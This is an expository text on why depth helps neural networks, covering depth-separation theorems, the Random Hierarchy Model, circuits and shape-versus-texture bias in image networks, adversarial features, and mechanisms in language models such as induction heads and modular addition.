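At x = 0.35, the three tent values are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and the formula gives 0.125, the same value the ten bumps gave. With ten terms, the error is never more than 0.00000024. This takes ten layers of three units, two for the tent map and one for the running total. A single hidden layer would need more than 700 units for the same accuracy. The deep network's output is identical to that of the bump construction with 1,024 intervals, but the deep network stores none of the values and calculates each one only when an input requires it.

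In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2016) used tent maps to extract the binary digits of a number, then multiplied it by another number with a procedure like long multiplication. The network's width and depth need to grow only with the logarithm of the accuracy. They also proved that if the depth is fixed, the width must grow as a power of the accuracy for any smooth function that is curved over a substantial part of its domain.

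Repeated tent maps are an extreme model of real tasks, though. After ten of them, the slope is 1,024, so changing the input by less than a thousandth can move the output from 0 to 1.

### Functions that need a second hidden layer

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved that one extra layer can exponentially reduce the width a network needs, for a function whose slope grows much more slowly. They compared two-layer networks, which have one hidden layer followed by a weighted sum, with three-layer networks, which have two hidden layers. Their function is approximately radial, meaning its value depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. With d inputs, a three-layer network can compute it with a width that grows as a power of d. Any two-layer network narrower than about e^(cd), where c is a constant, has a mean squared error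 above a level that does not shrink as d grows. The theorem covers practically all activation functions and puts no limit on the size of the weights.

A radial function is easy for a three-layer network to approximate because it depends only on the squared distance from the origin, which the network can compute as an intermediate result. The first hidden layer approximates the square of each input, as the bump construction does, and these squares add up to the squared distance. The second hidden layer then only has to compute a function of that one number.

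A two-layer network has no earlier layer in which to compute the squared distance. Its output is a sum of hidden units, each of which varies in only one direction. To show that such a sum needs exponentially many units to approximate the radial function in their theorem, Eldan and Shamir split both the network's function and the radial function into waves. They represented each wave as a point whose direction from the origin is the direction in which the wave varies, and whose distance from the origin is the wave's frequency. All the waves of a single hidden unit lie on one line through the origin. Allowing for the distribution of the inputs thickens the line into a tube, so k hidden units fill k tubes. The waves of a radial function are spread evenly over all directions. In d dimensions, one tube covers only about e^(−d) of the directions at high frequencies, so the tubes miss nearly all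 of the function's high-frequency part unless k is exponentially large. The function in the theorem has a large high-frequency part because it consists of roughly d² thin shells around the origin, each with the value 1 or −1.

This function and the distribution of inputs are artificial. Safran and Shamir extended the result to a more natural function, the indicator of a ball, which is 1 for inputs within a given distance of the origin and 0 for all others. A thin shell is a large ball minus a slightly smaller one. If a two-layer network of moderate width could approximate any ball closely, then about 2d² such networks could be combined into one two-layer network that approximates the function made of shells, which the earlier result shows is impossible. Because the networks' errors add up, the argument only rules out errors smaller than about 1/d⁴ for each ball. With 100 inputs, this is one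 hundred-millionth, so the theorem by itself does not show that two-layer networks do badly on balls in practice.

Safran and Shamir trained networks to tell whether points lie inside a ball in 100 dimensions, using 500,000 examples. A three-layer network with hidden layers of 100 and 20 units did clearly better than a two-layer network with 800 hidden units and about eight times as many weights. Widening the two-layer network from 100 to 200 units helped much more than widening it from 400 to 800. Safran and Shamir attribute the gap to limits on what two-layer networks can represent, but the experiment cannot rule out that the wide network could represent a better solution and training failed to find it.

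A later paper, *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2024), proves an exponential gap between two and three layers for functions whose slope stays bounded as the number of inputs grows. There are no comparable theorems for, say, five layers against six. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) explains this by a connection to an old problem about threshold circuits, which are networks of gates that output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds some value and 0 otherwise. The paper shows that a ReLU network of fixed depth and moderate size can be replaced by one about three times as deep whose weights are also moderate, and that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can imitate this deeper network. A separation beyond depth four would therefore prove that small threshold circuits of some fixed depth cannot compute certain functions. Decades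 of attempts to prove this have failed, and there are reasons to think that the usual methods of proof cannot succeed. The lack of theorems for six layers is therefore not evidence that a sixth layer is useless. Telgarsky's theorem avoids the obstacle because the number of layers in his networks grows with the difficulty of the task.

### What training does with the extra layers

All these theorems concern networks whose weights a mathematician has chosen. Hanin and Rolnick asked how many linear pieces ordinary networks have. They proved that with random initial weights, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

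(T·N)ⁿ / n!

where N is the total number of units, n is the number of inputs, and T depends on how steep the units' responses are and how widely the biases vary. Depth does not appear in the formula. A network with three layers of 20 units should have about as many regions as a single layer of 60.

They then trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counted the regions on flat two-dimensional slices through the input space. For a network with N units, the count started at around N²/2, which is 1,800 for 60 units. It fell slightly during training and then recovered, but never grew exponentially. Nor did it when the networks had to memorise random data, a task on which extra regions would have helped.

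The tent map shows why large piece counts are rare. If we halve its output weights, it peaks at 1/2 instead of 1. The second unit in the next layer switches on only above 1/2, so it never becomes active, and ten such layers have the same two pieces as one. To multiply the pieces, every layer has to produce outputs that repeatedly cross the next layer's switching points. Random weights are very unlikely to do this, and gradient descent does not seem to find weights that do it easily.

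However, the number of pieces is only one measure of what depth provides. The three-layer network for the ball gains from computing the squared distance first, regardless of how many pieces it has. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem also does not guarantee that T stays small during training, so the evidence for trained networks comes from their experiments.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, found a more basic obstacle. They studied fractal data, which has coarse features and progressively finer detail, and which only deep networks can represent efficiently. They proved that gradient-based training is still likely to fail when most of the data depends on the fine detail. For at least some of these distributions, a deep network can learn the task only if a shallower network can approximate it well. They conjecture that this holds in general.

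For example, at the start of training on the 1,024 points with alternating labels, the network's output usually changes little from one point to the next. A small change in a weight then shifts the output at neighbouring points by similar amounts, which helps with one label and hurts with the next. These effects nearly cancel out, so the gradient contains almost no information about how to reach the right weights, even though they exist.

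If the conjecture is right, the functions with the largest depth separations are poor examples of what depth does in practice. Depth could still help with functions that a shallow network can approximate roughly but cannot learn accurately. The ball may be one of them. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) uses lower bounds for balls to prove a separation in what training can achieve, rather than in what networks can represent.

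Depth can also reduce the number of training examples a network needs. In 2024, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues studied networks of unlimited width whose weights must stay small, as measured by the sum of their squares. They showed that for some functions, the number of examples needed grows as a power of the number of inputs with three layers, but exponentially with two. If two-layer networks can learn a function from a moderate number of examples, so can three-layer networks. This advantage of depth does not depend on any limit on width, but the result assumes a learning rule that finds a network with small weights, and does not show that gradient descent is such a rule.

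### The Random Hierarchy Model

A known task structure makes it easier to see when gradient descent does benefit from depth. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) designed such a task, called the Random Hierarchy Model. It generates each input from its class in several levels, much as a grammar generates sentences. It replaces the class with a group of high-level features, then each of these with a group of lower-level features, and so on down to the input. At every level, the same feature can be written in several equivalent ways, called synonyms. The network receives only inputs and their classes, and has to learn to classify new inputs.

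Here is a small example with two levels, groups of two and two synonyms for everything.

| Symbol | Can be written as |
|---|---|
| Class A | pq or qr |
| Class B | pr or rq |
| p | xx or xy |
| q | yy or yz |
| r | zz or zx |

Class A might become qr and then yzzx. Replacing yz with its synonym yy changes the input but never the class. Each of the two classes has eight possible inputs, so a network could memorise all 16.

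Memorising soon becomes impossible as the hierarchy grows. A hierarchy with L levels, groups of size s, m synonyms and c classes has c·m^((s^L − 1)/(s − 1)) possible inputs, each with s^L features. With four levels, groups of two, eight synonyms and eight classes, there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible inputs of 16 features each.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks of different depths on such tasks. Deep convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every patch of the input, needed about c·m^L examples, or 32,768 in this case. Results were similar for fully connected networks with more layers than the hierarchy has levels. Two-layer networks needed a fixed share of all possible inputs, so the number of examples they need grows exponentially with the length of the input.

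The evidence for two-layer networks is narrow. They were measured only on hierarchies with two levels and groups of two, where inputs have four features. With eight classes and eight synonyms, there are 4,096 possible inputs, and the formula for deep networks gives 512. The exponential gap at greater depths is an extrapolation. The comparison did favour the two-layer networks, though, because they only had to reduce their error to 70% of that of random guessing, while the deep networks had to reach 10%.

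The deep networks learned to treat synonyms as equivalent. Cagnetta and colleagues replaced groups of input features with their synonyms and measured how much each layer's activity changed, relative to the difference between two unrelated inputs. In trained networks, the second and later layers hardly responded to the replacement. The networks stopped responding to synonym changes at the same number of training examples at which they began to succeed on new inputs. Treating synonyms alike also makes the problem much smaller, because once a layer represents yy and yz in the same way, the next layer has half as many symbols to deal with.

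The network can discover synonyms because they have the same statistical relation to the class. In the small example, an input that begins with yy or yz always belongs to class A, and one that begins with zz or zx always belongs to class B. If it begins with xx or xy, the two classes are equally likely. Grouping the opening pairs by how often they occur with each class therefore recovers p, q and r, although these symbols never appear in the training examples. With more levels and more synonyms, the differences between groups shrink to about m^(−L/2). Detecting a difference of size δ takes around 1/δ² examples, so the network needs around m^L examples to tell the groups apart.

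A two-layer network that must be trained on a fixed share of all possible inputs behaves much like a stored table. The deep network can be described as both a pattern recogniser and an algorithm. Each layer can do its part by matching short groups of symbols against templates, but together the layers carry out something like parsing, with the hidden symbols as intermediate results. The sensitivity measurements support this account, but altering the intermediate results would test it more directly.

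Depth alone is not enough for this. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained deep networks whose features barely changed during training, as in the kernel limit of infinite width. These networks again needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy exactly.

### Proofs about hierarchical learning

Since 2025, several papers have proved that gradient descent can learn hierarchical functions. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) studies functions that compress their input in stages. In one example, a linear map reduces d random inputs to √d values. A cubic polynomial acts on each value, a weighted sum combines the results into a single number, and a final function converts that number into the answer. With d = 10,000, the number of dimensions falls to 100 and then to 1.

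A three-layer network can learn these stages in order. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about d^1.5 examples each to find the linear map and the weighted sum, or about a million each with d = 10,000 inputs. It then needs only a small number of examples, which does not depend on d, to learn the final curve. A method with a fixed kernel needs around d² examples, or 100 million, to learn even the simplest part of the function. The proof requires each layer to be trained separately, but Dandi and colleagues found the same reduction in dimensions in simulations where all the layers trained together, as is usual.

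Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn the Random Hierarchy Model from roughly m^L examples, in line with the earlier experiments. They train one layer at a time, starting from the input, and each layer learns to predict the class from the first group of symbols alone. It cannot do this well, but its output approaches the probability of each class given that group. In the small example, yy and yz both produce "certainly A", while xx and xy both produce "half and half". These two outputs identify the hidden symbols q and p respectively, and the next layer takes them as input.

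The proof makes the network's task considerably easier by matching its architecture to the hierarchy, including the size of the groups, and by training only a linear map in each layer, on top of fixed random features. The theorem covers only the deep network. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples is still a conjecture, supported by experiments and informal arguments.

The method depends on individual hidden symbols being correlated with the class, and in some hierarchies they are not. Suppose that class A is pq or qp, class B is pp or qq, p is 00 or 11, and q is 01 or 10. Class A then contains exactly the strings with an odd number of ones. Every opening pair is equally common in both classes, so a layer trained to predict the class from the first pair learns nothing. The same is true of longer versions of this task, which is known as parity. Eldan and Shamir note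 that a single hidden layer with about as many units as inputs is enough to represent parity. However, parity is hard to learn from the final answers alone.

Training data that includes the intermediate answers removes this difficulty. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) studies examples with many labels each, where the simplest labels are simple functions of the input and the others are simple functions of simpler labels. For parity, the extra labels could record whether each pair of digits contains an odd number of ones, then each group of four, and so on. Daniely proved that a residual network, whose layers add to a running sum as a transformer's do, can learn all the labels efficiently when trained layer by layer, even if the data doesn't mark which ones are simple. Earlier proofs covered only functions that fairly shallow networks can compute. Daniely's goes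 further, because for any circuit of moderate size there is a set of labels from which the network learns to compute what the circuit computes.

The theorem assumes that every training example comes with all its labels. Daniely acknowledges that real data sets usually provide only one, so a photograph might be labelled "dog" but not "animal". But he suggests that the internet supplies a very large number of labels, from very simple to very complex, and that large language models succeed partly because of this. On that view, people who write down their reasoning, or name the parts of what they describe, give a network some of the intermediate results it would otherwise have to discover. This is still a hypothesis, because his proof concerns an idealised set of labels and nobody has shown that ordinary text contains the hierarchy it requires.

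## What image networks detect

Photographs seem to have a hierarchy like the Random Hierarchy Model's, with edges making up parts and parts making up objects. But no grammar lists the hidden symbols in photographs, so researchers have to find out what a trained network's units respond to.

### How researchers find what a unit responds to

The simplest way to study what a unit detects is to run many images through the network and look at those that activate the unit most. If they all show dog heads, the unit may detect dog heads, or it may only detect fur, which appears in the same photographs. Looking only at the top images can also miss a weaker response to something else.

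Feature visualisation constructs an image instead of searching for one. It uses derivatives, as training does, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. Each step replaces every pixel value x with x + η·∂a/∂x, where a is the unit's activity before ReLU and η is again the step size. For example, the edge unit has the template (−1, 0, 1) in each row. If the starting patch has a brightness of 5 everywhere, each step darkens the left column and brightens the right one, until they reach the limits of 0 and 9. The middle column stays at 5 because its weight is zero. The result is a picture of an edge. Every change helps to activate the unit, so a pattern that merely tends to occur alongside the pattern the unit detects should not appear.

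However, one picture shows only one way to activate a unit. The small network that detects edges responds when either side is bright, but the starting patch determines which side ends up bright in the picture, so the picture doesn't show that the mirror image works too. Pictures for later layers can also look very unnatural. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show a geometrically impossible picture for a dog-head unit and use photographs to confirm what the unit detects.

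Researchers can also see how a unit computes its response by tracing its weights from the previous layer. But as Olah points out in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (convolutional neural networks), the weights make sense only to someone who already understands the units they connect. Many units respond to several unrelated things, which superposition would explain. One unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected units each respond to five things, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections. Networks also have many small weights whose role nobody has worked out.

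### From edges to cars

Olah and colleagues applied these methods to InceptionV1, an image network developed at Google. It learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

Units in the network's first layers respond to edges at particular angles, changes of colour and small patches of texture. By the fifth layer, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, units detect curves, circles, spirals, triangles, eyes and very small heads. Later layers contain units for floppy ears, wheels and windows, and then for dog heads and cars. Some units were unexpected, such as an early group that responds to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other. This probably helps the network find an object's boundary when the background is out of focus.

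Olah and colleagues studied the curve detectors most closely. These units respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each covers a different range of orientations. Their main inputs are simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, which they combine through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. The large positive weights on this grid form a curve. At each point along this curve, simpler detectors with a similar orientation raise the unit's activity, and those with the opposite orientation lower it.

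The dog-head circuit spans four layers. One set of units responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, and each suppresses the other. A later unit takes input from both sets and responds to heads facing either way, much as the small network combined two edge units. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout without first separating the two directions.

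The car detector also depends on where the parts are. It combines units for windows, car bodies and wheels, with the windows at the top of its patch and the wheels at the bottom. The table shows a simplified version with invented weights and a bias of −2. Each input is 1 if the part is present and 0 otherwise.

| Input | Weight | Car | Upside-down car | Stack of wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows in the top half | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
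| Windows in the bottom half | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels in the top half | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wheels in the bottom half | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car body | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| After the bias | | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| After ReLU | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This is still template matching, but the templates are made of parts instead of pixels. The same edge detectors help detect wheels, faces and buildings, so the network does not need a separate set of features for each of its 1,000 categories.

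Because each layer uses the previous layer's results, we could also call the sequence a simple algorithm. Olah and colleagues proposed testing their accounts of circuits by editing the weights, and planned to do this for the dog-head circuit, but "Zoom In" does not report any results from this test.

The best check so far concerns curves. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves. Its units responded to artificial curves of various sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as InceptionV1's. The mechanism the paper describes is therefore enough to detect curves, although InceptionV1 may use others as well. The evidence for the dog-head and car circuits is weaker because it comes mainly from reading the weights and looking at images.

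### Texture against shape

A car detector made from wheels and windows suggests that networks recognise objects by their shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with 1,280 images whose shape and texture belong to different categories, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one image in the textures of another. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. The table covers only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

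| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, so the network design that contained the car detector was also biased towards texture. The two findings are compatible because some of the "textures" were repeated objects, such as many bottles side by side, and detectors for parts would respond to those too.

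Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. After training on these images, ResNet-50 classified by shape 81% of the time instead of 22%. It was also more accurate on almost every kind of distorted image, though not on blurred ones. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs does little to encourage this. A network whose units each covered at most 9 × 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, against 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. On the repainted images, a network with the same restriction reached only 10.0%.

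Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion that these networks favour texture. They object that the textures in the test images still contained colours and local shapes, and that they filled the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage in networks that add up evidence from the whole image. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also argue that when cues conflict, a conspicuous cue can determine the network's answer even if the network could classify images without it.

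They therefore suppressed one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting an image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also disrupts the shapes of parts. A smoothing filter reduces texture but keeps most strong edges. They tested 20 people and 12 networks. The table gives some of the results, as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

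| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Reduced texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (a transformer trained on images with text) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

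With basic training, ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from 6 × 6 shuffling than from reduced texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training of the same architecture more than doubled the accuracy that remained after 6 × 6 shuffling.

The comparison between shape and texture is not quite even, though. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture, while 6 × 6 shuffling leaves about 18% of the shape. Removing shape might therefore reduce performance more even if the network relied on both cues equally. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, and some modern training methods include similar distortions. The comparison between people and networks is more reliable, because both classified the same altered images.

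The two papers' findings differ less than their titles suggest. In both, ResNet-50 with ordinary training relies on local detail more than people do, and different training reduces this difference. The main disagreement is whether that detail is texture or local shape. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and that those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

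Researchers are still developing methods for making convolutional networks use shape, as in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026). The evidence supports the claim that basic training on ImageNet makes these networks depend heavily on local detail, but it no longer supports the stronger claim that they have an inherent texture bias.

### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

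People can see texture and local shape, but they hardly notice the small changes that make networks misclassify images known as adversarial examples. These changes can have a large effect because they add up. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, consists of 3,072 numbers. If a unit's weights are all 1 or −1, and every number changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the weighted sum, the sum rises by about 31. Random changes of the same size would typically alter it by about 0.6.

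Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial changes to images work by altering patterns that do predict the category. They define useful and robust features for two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and features f with an average of zero. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even after the most damaging small change to each image. A useful feature that is not robust helps to classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its relationship to the category.

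To isolate these features, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a different category, then labelled it with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels. The table gives the accuracy for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with far fewer categories.

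| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New category chosen at random for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Same new category for all images of a kind | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that relies on visible content will call the dogs in the test set "cats" and be wrong every time. An accuracy of 43.7%, when guessing would give 10%, must come from the patterns in the small changes. Gabriel Goh found, in a reply to the paper, that visible content can contribute slightly when the labels are random.

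The same idea explains why changes designed to fool one network often fool others, because different networks learn the same fragile patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, the architectures that learned most from these images were also the most easily fooled by changes designed for the original network.

Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not fool other networks and cannot be used to train a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" because they come from blind spots in one set of weights. *Ignition Phase* (2025) still attributes adversarial examples mainly to non-robust features. People can also make some sense of certain adversarial changes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes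 experiments in which people guessed, at rates well above chance, which labels computers would give to adversarial images.

A network that uses non-robust features is still recognising patterns, but not ones that people use. These features also complicate feature visualisation. Researchers often constrain the images they construct to look natural, and Ilyas and colleagues argue that such constraints hide features that are predictive but mean nothing to people. A clear picture of a wheel may therefore show only part of what activates a unit.

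### How wide and deep image networks differ

Width and depth also affect which features an image network learns. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, compared wide and deep ResNets (residual networks). Layers can have different numbers of units, so the researchers did not compare units directly. For each layer, they made a table of how similar its activity was for every pair of images. They then compared the tables of two layers, K and L, with a measure called centred kernel alignment:

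CKA(K, L) = (K′·L′) / √((K′·K′)(L′·L′))

K′ and L′ are the tables after subtracting the average of each row and column, and the dot means multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding the products. A value of 1 means both layers have the same pattern of similarities.

In networks that were large for their training data, many consecutive layers had nearly identical representations, a pattern Nguyen and colleagues call block structure. It appeared when networks were made wider or deeper, and narrower networks developed it when there was less training data. Most of the variation in these layers' activity lay along a single direction, which each layer passed on to the next. Many of the layers added little to the classification, since simple classifiers trained on successive layers hardly improved from one to the next, and removing some of the layers barely reduced accuracy.

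Layers outside the block were similar across training runs, but the block was different each time. In a follow-up paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the block to a small group of images that produced much stronger activity than the rest. These images had blue backgrounds in one run and white backgrounds in another. When the researchers left out the 10% of images with the largest effect, the block disappeared from the comparison in all three runs they examined. They could also prevent the block from forming during training without losing accuracy. The block therefore mostly reflects simple properties such as background colour, and is not necessary for recognising objects. These results come from large networks trained on small data sets, so they may not apply to models trained on far more data.

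Extra width often helped more than extra depth on small images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, a network with 164 layers reached 73.9% accuracy. One with 26 layers and twice the width reached 75.8%, with roughly 60% as many weights.

Wide and deep networks with the same overall accuracy made different mistakes. Their accuracy differed by a statistically significant amount on 419 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, when chance alone would produce about 50 such differences. Wide networks did slightly better on scenes, such as seashores, libraries and bookshops, while deep networks did slightly better on consumer goods.

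| ImageNet categories | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| 68 kinds of structure or geological formation | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| 62 kinds of consumer goods | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| 118 kinds of dog | 81.6% | 81.6% |

These differences are reliable but tiny, at about three images in a thousand. They may arise because scenes depend on many features at once, while objects depend more on parts assembled in steps, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

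Width can also change the features a network learns without changing its accuracy on the original task. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) compared wide and narrow networks with the same accuracy and found that the wide networks' features contained more information about the input. A linear classifier trained on those features for a new task did substantially better than one trained on the narrow networks' features.

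## Rules of thumb and algorithms found inside language models

Researchers have traced computations inside language models much as they traced the dog-head and car circuits in InceptionV1. Their findings range from stored associations between words to a complete algorithm for one kind of arithmetic.

### Stored associations

The part of a transformer that most resembles a collection of templates is the MLP. Leaving out the biases, an MLP with N hidden units computes

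MLP(x) = σ(k₁·x)v₁ + … + σ(k_N·x)v_N

where x is a token's residual stream, kᵢ is the list of weights into unit i, and vᵢ is the list of weights out of it. Each kᵢ is a template, and the strength of the match decides how much of the vector vᵢ the MLP adds to the residual stream. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues pointed out that this is almost the formula for a key-value memory, which compares an input with stored keys and returns a mixture of the values that go with them. (These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention.) The only difference is that such a memory applies softmax to the matches, so that they add up to one.

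Geva and colleagues found that the keys respond to particular topics or short sequences of words, and that the values raise the scores of words that could plausibly come next. For example, one unit might respond to text ending in "the United" and raise the scores of "States", "Kingdom" and "Nations". An MLP typically has four times as many hidden units as the residual stream has dimensions, so a model of width 4,096 would have 16,384 of these pairs in every layer. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the original units are nearly as interpretable as the features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split a layer's activity into many rarely active parts.

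A single MLP is therefore well described as a pattern recogniser but, as with ReLU networks, it does not follow that the whole model is too.

### Copying with two attention steps

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own query, key and value weights. Some are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Suppose a text begins "Zora Quill laughed because Zora", with one token per word. A model can predict "Quill" by finding the first "Zora" and copying the token after it, even if this name never occurred in its training data.

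First, a head in an early layer attends from each token to the previous one and copies the previous token's identity into the current token's residual stream.

| Position | Token | Information added by the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zora | none |
| 2 | Quill | comes after "Zora" |
| 3 | laughed | comes after "Quill" |
| 4 | because | comes after "laughed" |
| 5 | Zora | comes after "because" |

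In the second step, the induction head turns the fifth token into a query that matches "comes after 'Zora'". Only the second token has a key that fits. If that key scores 6 and the other four score 0, softmax gives the second token a weight of 0.99. The head then copies "Quill" to the fifth position, which raises the score of "Quill" as the next token. The induction head has to be in a later layer than the first head because, without the first step, the second token's residual stream would hold only "Quill", and a query about "Zora" would have nothing to match.

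*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) used random sequences of tokens to look for induction heads among the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. A head's score was the share of its attention weight that it gave to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. About 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98. Random sequences are very unlikely to occur in training data, so a stored table cannot explain this. The heads follow a general procedure with an intermediate result, which makes them a small algorithm for copying. But copying is only a rule of thumb for predicting text, because the word that followed last time may not follow again. After "Dr Patel and Dr", for example, copying gives "Patel", which is probably wrong.

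In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to use information and examples in its input without any change to its weights. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), their main evidence was that the heads appear abruptly early in training and that disabling them removes most in-context learning. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) examined a model with 66 billion weights. The heads that mattered most when the input included a few worked examples scored higher on matching than those that mattered most without examples.

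In large models, this evidence is mostly behavioural. Weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they copy and then tried to show that the same heads do more than this copying. The two-step mechanism is well established for small models, but a head in a large model could pass the copying test and also do other things.

### An algorithm for modular addition

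Modular addition works like a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 50 is 37, because the count returns to 0 after 112. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported that some small networks trained on tasks of this general kind fitted all their training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, these networks reached perfect accuracy on the new examples too. They called this late generalisation "grokking", and found that it took more training when there were fewer training examples.

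In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network of this kind computes. They trained a one-layer transformer with a width of 128 and 512 MLP units on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%, which the network could not have achieved just by storing the answers to the training pairs.

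The network places each number a on a circle, representing it by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers lie around the circle in order, with 50 at 159.3° and 100 at 318.6°. These angles add up to 477.9°, which is a full turn plus 117.9°, the position of 37. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn returns to the same point.

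The network stores cosines and sines instead of angles, so it cannot simply add them. Its attention and MLP combine them according to two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For k = 1, the number 100 has cosine 0.750 and sine −0.662, and 50 has cosine −0.935 and sine 0.354. The first identity gives about −0.47, which is the cosine for 37, and the second gives about 0.88, which is the sine for 37.

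Finally, the network scores every possible answer c in proportion to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For c = 37, a + b − c is 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1. A single frequency does not separate the answers well. With k = 1, for example, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five other frequencies, which place neighbouring numbers far apart, and added up their scores. The table shows three of the 113 possible answers, with all frequencies weighted equally.

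| Frequency k | Answer 37 | Answer 38 | Answer 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

The waves all peak together only at the correct answer. Some wrong answers, such as 53, score high on several frequencies, but none totals more than 2.6.

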